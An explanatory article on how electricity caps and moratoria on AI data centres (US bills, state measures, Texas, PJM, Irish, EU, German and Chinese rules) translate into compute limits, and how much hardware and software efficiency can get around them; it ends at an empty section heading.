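# Energy limits on AI data centres: what they restrict and whether software can get around them

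## How does electricity become AI computation, and what counts as a workaround?

A data centre is one or more buildings that house large numbers of computers. An AI data centre holds mostly specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips are used for training, which produces an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both take a lot of electricity. One of the largest sites, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

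An energy limit is a rule that caps the electricity an AI data centre may use, or that bans building sites above a certain size. Legislators propose these limits for two reasons, to protect power grids and household bills and to slow AI itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, reflects both. Its official title refers to "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and one of its conditions for lifting the moratorium is that new sites do not raise consumers' electricity bills. The bill's definition of an AI data centre includes a threshold of 20 megawatts, so the example below uses a site of that size.

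Whether software can get around an energy limit depends on what happens between the grid connection and the finished model. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers the rule of thumb that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. The limit fixes the power. The efficiency is a chain of separate ratios, some of which an operator can improve by rewriting code and others only by buying new machines.

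### From the grid to the chip

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in watts or megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Energy is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours or joules (one joule is one watt for one second). A site that draws a steady 20 MW for 90 days uses 43,200 megawatt-hours. A site with twice the machines could draw 40 MW for 45 days, use the same energy and do about the same work. A limit on power therefore limits how fast a site can compute, but it limits the total computation only if time is also limited.

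Competition limits the length of a training run, at least loosely. If a run goes on too long, one that starts later with better hardware and methods will overtake it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, that is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years, and a 20 MW site could then do roughly eight times as much computation in a single run as it does in 90 days.

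Some of a site's power goes to cooling, lighting and power conversion instead of the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. At a PUE of 1.25, a 20 MW site has 16 MW left for its equipment. NVIDIA uses the same proportion in its illustrative budget for a 100 MW site, where 20 MW goes to facility overhead. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database. But a limit on peak power has to allow for the hottest day of the year, when cooling needs the most electricity. For that peak, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 at companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere.

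An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but it sits in a server with processors, memory, fans and power supplies, which also use power. Parshall gives the rating of a standard eight-GPU server as 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per GPU. At that rate, 16 MW can support about 12,500 H100s. The GPUs themselves then account for less than 9 MW of the original 20 MW.

That count could be too high or too low. It leaves out network switches and management computers, for which Epoch AI adds 14%. Including them would lower the count to about 11,000. But servers rarely draw their full rated power. The facility model in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 8.5 kW as a server's maximum draw, close to the 8.48 kW peak that Parshall cites for an eight-H100 machine in training. It multiplies this by the number of servers and a near-worst-case PUE, then adds a 5% engineering margin. With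 PUE held at 1.25, that formula gives about 14,300 H100s for the same 20 MW. A limit in megawatts therefore doesn't determine the exact number of chips, even when the type of chip is known.

### From the chip to the model

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion of them per second (989 TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, or about 780 billion per joule of server electricity. Software can't raise this maximum, which is set by the silicon, but it can use a coarser number format. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers.

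Real programs run far below the peak. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the operations per second that the model's own arithmetic requires, divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Training requires roughly six operations per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they still use electricity while they wait. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns that when memory is the bottleneck, a GPU can look fully busy while its model FLOP utilisation drops.

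Meta's engineers reported 43% on 8,192 H100s and 38% on 16,384 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so 40% is a fair assumption for a site of this size. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the 20 MW site performs:

12,549 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Per joule from the grid, that is about 250 billion useful operations, a third of what the chip's peak would suggest.

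The same number of FLOP produces a better model each year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the computation a developer performs multiplied by the gain in efficiency over an earlier method. If new methods need a tenth of the computation to reach a given level of performance, then 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP with those methods count as 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

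Capability, meaning what the model can do, is the last step in the chain and the hardest to measure. More effective compute generally makes a model more capable, but researchers mostly judge capability from benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on those without making it much more useful. The output of inference is easier to measure because answers can be counted. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out that output per second per watt is the same quantity as output per joule. Under a fixed power budget, any reduction in energy per answer therefore allows more answers per second.

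Operators can improve some of these links much more than others. PUE depends mostly on the cooling plant and the climate, although control software can reduce it slightly, and even a perfect PUE would increase the example site's computation by a factor of only 1.25. Software largely determines utilisation, but utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it could add a factor of at most 2.5. Perfecting both would multiply the site's computation by about three. At Epoch AI's central guess, better algorithms and data deliver an equivalent gain in six months, and nobody has identified a comparable ceiling on them. If software does get around energy limits, it will probably be through better algorithms and data, which would not change the site's electricity use.

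### The same megawatts on a 2026 chip

Operations per joule improve when the operator replaces the chips. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, is in full production and comes in racks of 72. NVIDIA lists its peak as 4,000 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 with 8-bit numbers, about four times and nine times the H100's. It also draws far more power than the H100. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows about 225 kW for a rack of 64, or 3.5 kW each, so 16 MW would run about 4,550 GPUs. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, gives nearly the same density, with 1,152 Rubin GPUs in 5 MW, or 4,608 in 20 MW.

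NVIDIA advertises a much higher density of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, which would put 8,000 in the example site. This density relies on power-management software that keeps the chips below their maximum draw. NVIDIA derives it from an inference scenario at a PUE of 1.1 and says that training leaves less headroom. The table includes this density as an upper bound, and every row assumes 40% utilisation for 90 days.

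| Chips in the 20 MW site | Number | FLOP with 16-bit numbers | FLOP with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12,549 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Rubin at full power | about 4,600 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Rubin at NVIDIA's advertised density | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

At full power, the new chip gets about one and a half times as much computation from the same electricity with 16-bit numbers, and a little over three times as much with 8-bit numbers. Most of the gain is therefore available only to developers whose training software can tolerate less precise arithmetic.

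The 40% utilisation figure is also a less safe assumption for Rubin than for the H100. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on NVIDIA's B300, the generation before Rubin, that reached a steady 21%, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, the full-power Rubin site would perform about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, less than the H100 site at 40%. One run on one model does not establish what is normal for new hardware, but it shows that poor utilisation can cancel a new chip's whole advantage.

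Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so a fixed number of megawatts can power about twice as much computation after two years of replacing chips. The Senate bill would halt upgrades to existing sites as well as construction of new ones, and the ban on upgrades may cover replacing chips.

Analysts compare sites with different hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given performance. The conversion depends on the number format, which matters a good deal if a law ever uses the unit. Epoch AI converts at 8 bits, so one Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which Parshall examines, converts at 16 bits, so one Rubin counts as 4. The full-power Rubin site therefore counts as about 41,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, or about 19,000 at 16 bits.

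### Four kinds of workaround

A workaround is any way of maintaining AI output that a limit would otherwise reduce. Efficiency means getting more AI output from each joule, and rescheduling means doing the same work at another time. Both comply with the limit. Relocation means moving the work, or the electricity supply, outside the limit's reach, and concealment means doing work without declaring it. Whether any of these counts as evasion depends on the limit's purpose.

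Lancium, which develops powered land for data centres, plans to use two NVIDIA products, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*. One is meant to fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power allocation, which is an efficiency gain. A grid operator has no reason to object, because the site draws no more than its allocation. But if a government had chosen that allocation to hold back AI, the product would make the limit considerably looser without breaking any rule.

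Lancium's other product, DSX Flex, lowers a site's demand when the grid is short of power, which allows rescheduling. Suppose the grid operator asks the 20 MW site to halve its draw for four hours on each of ten hot days during the 90-day run. If computation falls in step with power, the site loses the equivalent of 20 hours out of 2,160, just under 1%, and the run finishes less than a day late. The grid gets back 10 MW during the hours it needs it, which fully meets the aim of a rule about peak demand but does almost nothing to slow AI, if that was the rule's purpose.

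Relocation can involve moving the power supply while the computers stay where they are. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported that in March 2026 President Trump invited large technology companies to the White House to commit to generating their own power. If such a plant keeps the site's demand off the grid, it addresses much of the worry about household bills without changing the amount of AI. The computing can also move abroad. That would fully satisfy a local grid operator, but Sanders's bill treats it as a loophole and would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

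Concealment is the exception because it defeats either kind of limit. In 2018, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, searched for unauthorised cryptocurrency mines in people's homes by watching for sustained spikes in electricity use, one of several such cases that Parshall collects. It cut off or fined customers whose computers drew more power than their connections could safely carry. The utility wanted to protect its wires, regardless of what the computers were calculating. A government trying to slow AI would also have wanted to find such machines, but in order to limit the computation.

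## What do energy limits on data centres actually restrict?

Most of the rules that people call energy limits on AI would leave a running data centre's electricity use uncapped. They govern whether a company may build a new site or connect it to the grid, what it must do in the few hours when the grid runs short, how much of its power goes to cooling, and who pays for the wires. Better software easily gets around some of these rules and has no bearing on others. The Senate's moratorium bill needs the closest reading because it is the only one aimed mainly at AI itself.

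### The Senate's moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4214, would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. The halt would last until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, the protection of workers and the local effects of data centres, and one of those laws expressly ended the halt. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 14 other Democrats sponsored its House companion, H.R. 9442, introduced on June 24, 2026. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law.

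What the limits restrict depends largely on how the bill defines an AI data centre. A site qualifies if it serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale" or set a minimum power for this test, so it could cover a 3 MW site that trains models. A site also qualifies, whatever it computes, if it exceeds 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or has liquid cooling that reaches individual components.

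The hardware test would catch almost any large, modern AI site. An eight-GPU H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, so two in a rack exceed the 20 kW limit, and a Rubin rack, at about 225 kW, is about eleven times the limit. Inspectors can check the hardware by walking through the building, without finding out what the computers are running. The test would therefore also catch a big liquid-cooled supercomputer used only to forecast the weather, which may seem like overreach. An operator could escape the hardware test by using air cooling and putting one server in each rack, but this would take much more floor space, and the operator would still have to argue that the AI work inside was not "at scale".

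Splitting a site into smaller pieces wouldn't help much either. Buildings on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites count together if one company owns, operates or controls them, so four neighbouring 6 MW halls owned by four subsidiaries of one company count as a single 24 MW data centre. The text leaves open whether a fibre-optic link makes two distant sites "connected". If it does, a company that divided a training run between two cities would legally be running one data centre.

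The bill's hardware test covers sites where either rated capacity or peak load is "in excess of" 20 MW. Power capping, which limits how much power the chips draw, lowers peak load but not rated capacity. The bill doesn't specify which equipment's rating counts. At NVIDIA's advertised density, a 20 MW site would hold 8,000 Rubin GPUs, which at 3.5 kW each could draw 28 MW without capping. If inspectors add up the ratings of the computing equipment, the site is well over the threshold. If they use the rating of the substation and cooling plant, the site is at exactly 20 MW, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

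The bill does not limit electricity use at existing sites. Operators could run every chip around the clock and keep installing better training software. Epoch AI's central estimate is that improvements in algorithms and data produce a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the computers in place when the bill is enacted could do the equivalent of ten times as much training a year later. A shortage of new machines might slow the research behind those gains, but the bill does not prohibit that research.

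The operator could also replace the chips only if that doesn't count as "upgrading", which the bill leaves undefined. There is a fairly strong case that it does count. The bill's definition of a data centre includes "equipment" and "server racks" as well as buildings, so swapping H100 racks for Rubin racks upgrades part of the data centre. This reading also fits the bill's purpose, since a ban on building would leave a large gap if operators could roughly triple their 8-bit computation by swapping chips.

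An operator's lawyers would point out that the bill's official title and the heading of the moratorium section mention only the construction of new data centres. They could argue that "upgrading" means enlarging the power supply or the cooling plant, and that changing servers is routine maintenance. Replacing a failed H100 with another H100 is surely a repair. The case is harder if an operator replaces worn-out H100s with a newer model because that is what the manufacturer now sells. The broader reading of "upgrading" seems better, but adding a sentence to the bill to clarify this would be more reliable than leaving it to a court.

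The bill's enforcement powers are weak. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report with eleven kinds of information about each site, including water use, noise, wages and energy use. The list does not include the number of chips, the amount of computation or the models trained.

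These are odd things to measure, given the bill's stated reasons. Most of its 16 findings are warnings about AI from company heads and scientists, or their calls to slow it down. Only one concerns electricity: Meta's site in Louisiana will use three times as much as the city of New Orleans. The press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) has the same emphasis. In it, Sanders argues that AI is changing society faster than Congress can understand it, and that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up. Ocasio-Cortez adds concerns about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills.

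A freeze on building data centres is a reasonable way to gain time, because new chips have to be installed somewhere and a large building with its own substation is hard to hide. But megawatts are only a proxy for AI, and a worse one each year as output per megawatt rises. Sanders has since introduced a separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets AI systems themselves.

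### State moratoria

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped towns and state agencies from accepting or approving applications for data centres with a load of 20 MW until November 1, 2027 (w.media, *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills (2026) vetoed it in April and wrote in her veto letter that she would have signed it with an exemption for one project in the town of Jay, where local officials wanted the jobs. Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026), about 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

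On the day of the veto, Mills signed LD 713, which excludes data centres from Maine's business development tax incentives, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. LD 713 does not restrict their electricity use.

News reports sometimes confuse three New York measures, two bills and an order by the governor. The earliest, S.9144, would have required an assessment of the industry and new statewide regulations before anyone could build another data centre. More than 100 local groups backed it, according to Yonkers Times' *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill*. In June the legislature instead passed S.10642, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026). As of September 2, the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on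 data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. Hochul had issued a narrower order in July.

For one year, S.10642 would bar the state's environmental department from issuing any permit to a data centre with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The bill does not distinguish between AI and other computing. It exempts sites already under construction and changes to existing permits. An operator that already has its permits could therefore replace every chip in the building, which S. 4214 probably forbids, and might be able to expand.

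Hochul's Executive Order 62 applies to data centres of 50 MW or more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), it pauses only the state environmental permits that officials have discretion to refuse. Local zoning and building permits are unaffected, so a project that needs only those could go ahead at any size. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. The law firm notes that the order sets no deadline for the environmental study that must come first, but the pause can last at most one year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). No other state had a statewide moratorium in force when Hochul signed the order, according to Quartz (2026).

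A data centre between 20 and 50 MW can run a lot of AI. Scaling the example site from 20 MW to 49 MW would give it roughly 30,000 H100s, or 11,000 Rubins at full power, and Hochul's order wouldn't apply to it.

The wording of the two thresholds also matters for software that limits a site's power use. Executive Order 62 covers sites that consume *or can consume* 50 MW, whereas S.10642 refers to peak demand. If a site could draw 60 MW but software kept it at or below 45 MW, the order would still cover it, because its wires and transformers could carry more. A rule with the same 50 MW threshold that counted only measured peak demand would not cover the site.

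### Grid connections and grid peaks

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre project in the queue for grid connections before any more could go forward. Data centres made up about 90% of the 474 GW of new requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Nobody expects developers to build all of that, and the audit is partly meant to identify which projects are real.

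About 300 large projects faced possible delays, though the order left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The commission soon softened the pause by letting ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, but it made the audit a condition each project must meet to get connected, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The audit covers each project's maturity, effects on the grid and the community, water supply, public subsidies and owners. ERCOT aimed to finish it by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

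A connection rule of this kind slows the delivery of new power but doesn't restrict chips that already have it. If anything, it makes efficiency more valuable, because an operator who can't get more electricity has a strong reason to get more computation from the existing supply.

Once a large site is connected, it falls under another Texas law, Senate Bill 6. The law, enacted in June 2025, sets disclosure and curtailment duties for loads of 75 MW or more (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Curtailment here means cutting demand in an emergency, when ERCOT might otherwise have to black out homes. As in the earlier example of ten hot days, these cuts relieve the grid when power is short, and the site loses very little computation.

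The board of PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, announced a similar proposal in January 2026. A large new customer could either bring new generation to the grid in return for firm power, meaning power that stays on during a shortage, or accept being curtailed before other customers when supplies run short. The plan would not limit how much power a site uses the rest of the time.

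Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, has set stricter terms. A policy adopted by its energy regulator in December 2025 requires each new data centre to provide generation or storage, on-site or nearby, that matches its requested demand and sells into the electricity market. Renewable projects in Ireland must eventually supply at least 80% of the data centre's yearly consumption. These conditions make a large site expensive, and some developers will presumably go elsewhere. But a developer who meets them may use the full connection for any kind of computing.

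### Efficiency ratios

European and Chinese rules address the efficiency of a data centre more than its total electricity use. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and efficiency every year, but it does not cap energy use or set a minimum efficiency.

Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act sets maximums for power usage effectiveness (PUE). A data centre that opens in July 2026 or later must reach a yearly average of 1.2 within two years. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The Act applies to data centres with a connected load of at least 300 kW, and violations can bring fines of up to €100,000. China's 2024 action plan for data centres sets similar targets of 1.25 for new large sites and 1.2 in the national computing hubs.

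A PUE limit can't restrain AI, because it counts every joule that reaches a server as useful. Swapping an H100 for a Rubin doesn't change PUE, and neither does a better training algorithm. If the site's power supply is fixed, lowering PUE to meet the limit frees electricity for computing. Lowering it from 1.25 to 1.2 at the 20 MW example site would increase the power available for equipment from 16 MW to 16.7 MW, enough for about 4% more chips.

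An operator can even improve its PUE by using more electricity. Suppose a site has 10 MW of computers and 3 MW of overhead, for a PUE of 1.3. If the operator adds 5 MW of computers and the overhead stays the same, the PUE falls to 1.2, although the site now draws 18 MW instead of 13 MW. In practice overhead rises with load, so the effect is weaker, but a half-empty data centre usually has a worse PUE than a full one.

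New York's S.10642 might produce a ratio that covers more of the computing itself. It would have a state authority set "energy consumption efficiency goals" for the design and operation of data centres of 1 MW or more, and operators would have one or two years to comply. The bill mentions the reuse of waste heat as an example but doesn't specify what the authority should measure. If the authority chose energy per unit of computing work, operators could comply by improving their software, and the goal would again allow any amount of AI.

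### Who pays for the electricity

Two bills in Congress address how data centres affect what other people pay for electricity. The stricter one is the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, or GRID Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Beginning 180 days after enactment, it would bar private companies from building or running a data centre with a demand of 20 MW or more unless all its energy, including backup, came from sources separate from the grid. New sites of that size could therefore use no grid electricity, but the Act would not limit how much they used from other sources. The Irish policy, by contrast, requires data centres to make their generation available to the grid.

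Existing sites would have ten years to disconnect. Until then, the Secretary of Energy would have to certify each year that a site does not raise other customers' rates, and a company could qualify by paying credits to offset its effect on rates. The Secretary would have to study several factors, including how much the site adds to peak demand on the grid. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, or $90 million over a 90-day training run. Electricity for that run at the 20 MW site would cost about $3.5 million, assuming $80 per megawatt-hour, so no operator would treat the fine as a routine expense.

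The other bill, H.R. 8033, is the *No Harm Data Centers Act*, which Representative Greg Landsman introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. It would leave data centres on the grid and make them pay the full cost of the lines and power plants that their demand requires. Federal regulators would set their rates, and a violation could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill covers facilities with a peak demand above 50 MW "behind a single point of interconnection". This threshold is much easier to avoid than the one in S. 4214, because two neighbouring 40 MW buildings with separate connections would not be covered.

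The bill also exempts power from cooperatives, the Tennessee Valley Authority and state- or city-owned utilities, and it doesn't apply in ERCOT's part of Texas. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, owns its utility, so the bill wouldn't affect rates there.

Some critics consider a moratorium unnecessary because of measures like these. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have misunderstood what drives electricity prices. By its figures, average U.S. prices are 6% lower than in 2010 after inflation, and they mostly follow the price of natural gas. ITIF ranks data centres near the bottom of the causes of recent increases, behind fuel, storm damage and the replacement of old equipment.

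ITIF also expects future demand to be manageable. Companies have announced more than 240 GW of new data centres but are building only a third of that. Demand peaks for only a few hours a year, so data centres that cut back in those hours can use spare capacity the rest of the time. Large companies can supply their own power, and utilities can write contracts that protect other customers. These contracts typically run for 15 years and require the data centre to pay for 85% of its expected load even if it uses less.

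A national average since 2010 is weak evidence about a recent boom concentrated in a few regions. In PJM's region, the price of guaranteeing enough generating capacity rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2025. ITIF blames gas prices and the need to back up wind and solar power, but PJM's independent market monitor attributed more than $9 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 capacity auction to existing and forecast data centre demand.

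The argument about contracts is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much of the past increase data centres caused. If data centres pay the full cost of their service and stay off the grid at peak times, their size poses little risk to other customers. But a site that must pay for 85% of its load anyway has little reason to use less, so when its software improves, it makes sense to run more AI on the same electricity. ITIF would welcome that, since it warns that a moratorium would let China overtake American companies. Cheaper protection for households would not address the fears in the findings of S. 4214.

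### One site under every rule

The table sets out what each rule measures and what happens to a site that falls foul of it.

| Rule and status | Unit | Threshold | Measuring point | Main purpose | Sanction or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 (bills) | MW of rated capacity or peak load | Over 20 MW plus 20 kW racks or liquid cooling; no minimum for AI "at scale" | Connected sites under common control | Slow AI | Inspections and loss of future permits; no fine |
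| Maine LD 307 (vetoed, April 2026) | MW of load | 20 MW | Project application | Study local effects | No approval until November 2027 |
| New York S.10642 (passed, June 2026; unsigned in early September) | MW of peak demand | 20 MW | Commonly controlled facilities at one site | Environment and bills | No new state environmental permit for a year |
| New York Executive Order 62 (signed, July 2026) | MW the site uses or could use | 50 MW | Whole facility | Environment and grid | State permits on hold |
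| Texas Senate Bill 6 (law, 2025) | MW of load | 75 MW | Grid connection | Prevent blackouts | Curtailment in emergencies |
| Texas audit (ordered, August 2026) | Projects in the queue | Data centres seeking a connection | ERCOT's queue | Check that projects are real and the grid can cope | No connection without passing |
| PJM plan (January 2026) | MW without matching new generation | Large new loads | Grid connection | Secure supply | Earlier curtailment |
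| Irish connection policy (December 2025) | MW of generation or storage | Equal to the site's requested demand | Grid connection | Secure supply | No connection |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) | kW of computing equipment | 500 kW | Whole site and its equipment | Transparency | Set by member states |
| German Energy Efficiency Act (2023) | PUE, yearly average | 1.2 for new sites; 1.5, later 1.3, for older ones | Whole site and its equipment | Save energy | Fine of up to €100,000 |
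| Chinese action plan (2024) | PUE | 1.25 for new large sites; 1.2 in hubs | Whole site and its equipment | Save energy | Refusal at the project's energy review |
| GRID Act (bill) | MW of demand | 20 MW, then no grid electricity | Grid connection | Household bills | At least $1 million a day |
| H.R. 8033 (bill) | MW of peak demand | Over 50 MW | Single point of interconnection | Household bills | Up to $10 million a day |

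If all the bills had passed, the owner of the existing 20 MW site with 12,549 H100s could still use 43,200 megawatt-hours over 90 days to train a model in any of these places, though the GRID Act would first require a certificate or a private power plant. S. 4214 would stop the owner from enlarging the site but not from starting the training run. Maine and New York would have restricted only new projects. The site is too small for Senate Bill 6 in Texas or H.R. 8033 to apply, and its PUE of 1.25 already meets the German limit for older sites.

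None of these rules caps the energy of a training run, and no government appears to have such a cap in force. The closest rule is the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which counts computation instead of electricity. Crossing it brings extra duties for the developer, not a ban.

Inference is even further from being limited. The EU's reporting scheme would record the site's total energy use for the year, without separating the energy used to train a model from that used to answer users' questions. S. 4214 would not require this breakdown either, so an official with both sets of reports could not work out how much energy went to each.

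## How much more AI can better software get from the same electricity?

None of these energy rules restricts the programs that an existing data centre runs, so its operator can get more AI from the same electricity for as long as researchers keep finding ways to make the software more efficient. Nobody knows how large those gains will be. Low estimates of the rate of progress imply that two years of better software would multiply the effective compute from the same chips by about 2.5, while Epoch AI's best guess implies that it would multiply it by 100.

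Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = power × time × operations per joule × algorithmic efficiency

A cap fixes the power available for training, and better software helps mostly through better algorithms and data. When a finished model answers requests, the equivalent measure is the energy used per answer.

### How software saves energy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, from memory. Batching lets a single reading serve many people's requests. *Where Do the Joules Go?*, a University of Michigan study, measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. However, larger batches make everyone wait longer for the next token, and a site with few users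 can't fill them.

Caching stores the intermediate results that a model computes for each token in a conversation, so the chip doesn't have to compute them again. This matters most for AI agents, which work in many steps and process everything they have read so far at each step. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) reports that its author used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks with a coding agent, almost all of them from this kind of re-reading. The article's energy estimate assumes that a cached token takes a tenth as much energy as a fresh one.

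The cache takes up memory, though, which leaves less room for a large batch. The Michigan team ran one 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary conversation and on reasoning problems. On the reasoning problems, its answers were eleven times as long, the largest batch that fitted in memory was 128 requests instead of 512, and each token took twice as much energy.

Mixture-of-experts models save energy by dividing most of their parameters into groups, called "experts", and using only a few groups for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. One mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at once, used 28% as much energy per token as a dense model with 32 billion, though the two may differ in quality. The chips still have to hold the idle experts in memory, so a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used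 more energy than the 32-billion-parameter dense model.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, so the chip moves less data and does more operations per second, but converting between formats adds steps. In the Michigan study, the 8-bit models used a median of 30% more energy than the 16-bit ones with 8 to 16 requests in a batch. With more than 64, they used only 11% less, although the 8-bit format doubles the chip's peak speed.

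In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) found that this can save energy when there are few requests, but used 26% more energy at a batch size of 128. It also found that the right combination of techniques saved up to 73% compared with unoptimised code.

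Changing a model's basic design can reduce the energy it uses on long documents. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, used 495 joules to process a 16,000-token prompt and generate a 1,000-token answer. Mamba2, a newer design, used 267 joules for the same prompt and answer lengths.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. But the 3% excludes the computation, and therefore the electricity, used to train the larger model. Distillation alone also won't make the small model better than the larger one. A developer with capped electricity can distil a rival's model to catch up, but if the cap covers everyone,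 there may be no stronger model to learn from.

### Google's 33-fold reduction

Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, a thirty-third of the figure a year earlier (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The earlier figure would have been about 8 Wh. The measurement covers idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling as well as the AI chips, which used 0.14 Wh.

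Google credits the whole reduction to software. Changes to the models made prompts 23 times more efficient, and keeping machines busier contributed another factor of 1.4. Together these give a factor of 32, which leaves almost none of the reduction to be explained by better chips or cooling. Google lists its custom chips among its efficiency efforts but doesn't give them a separate share.

The result depends heavily on how Google defines a median prompt. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the prompt in the middle of that ranking, and reports that model's average. If most users switch from a large model to a small, distilled one, the median can fall sharply even though the large model uses as much electricity per prompt as before. The saving is real, but it doesn't mean that Google can do all its AI work with a thirty-third of the electricity.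 The figure also leaves out the electricity used for training, including for the large models that Google distils.

Eight watt-hours was probably an inefficient starting point, too. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a very large model on H100s, which were already in use in 2024. The Microsoft team expects that known methods could reduce energy per query by a further 8 to 20 times. According to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, hardware and data centre improvements would supply a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, so most of the reduction would have to come from the models and the software that serves them.

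### How fast training becomes more efficient

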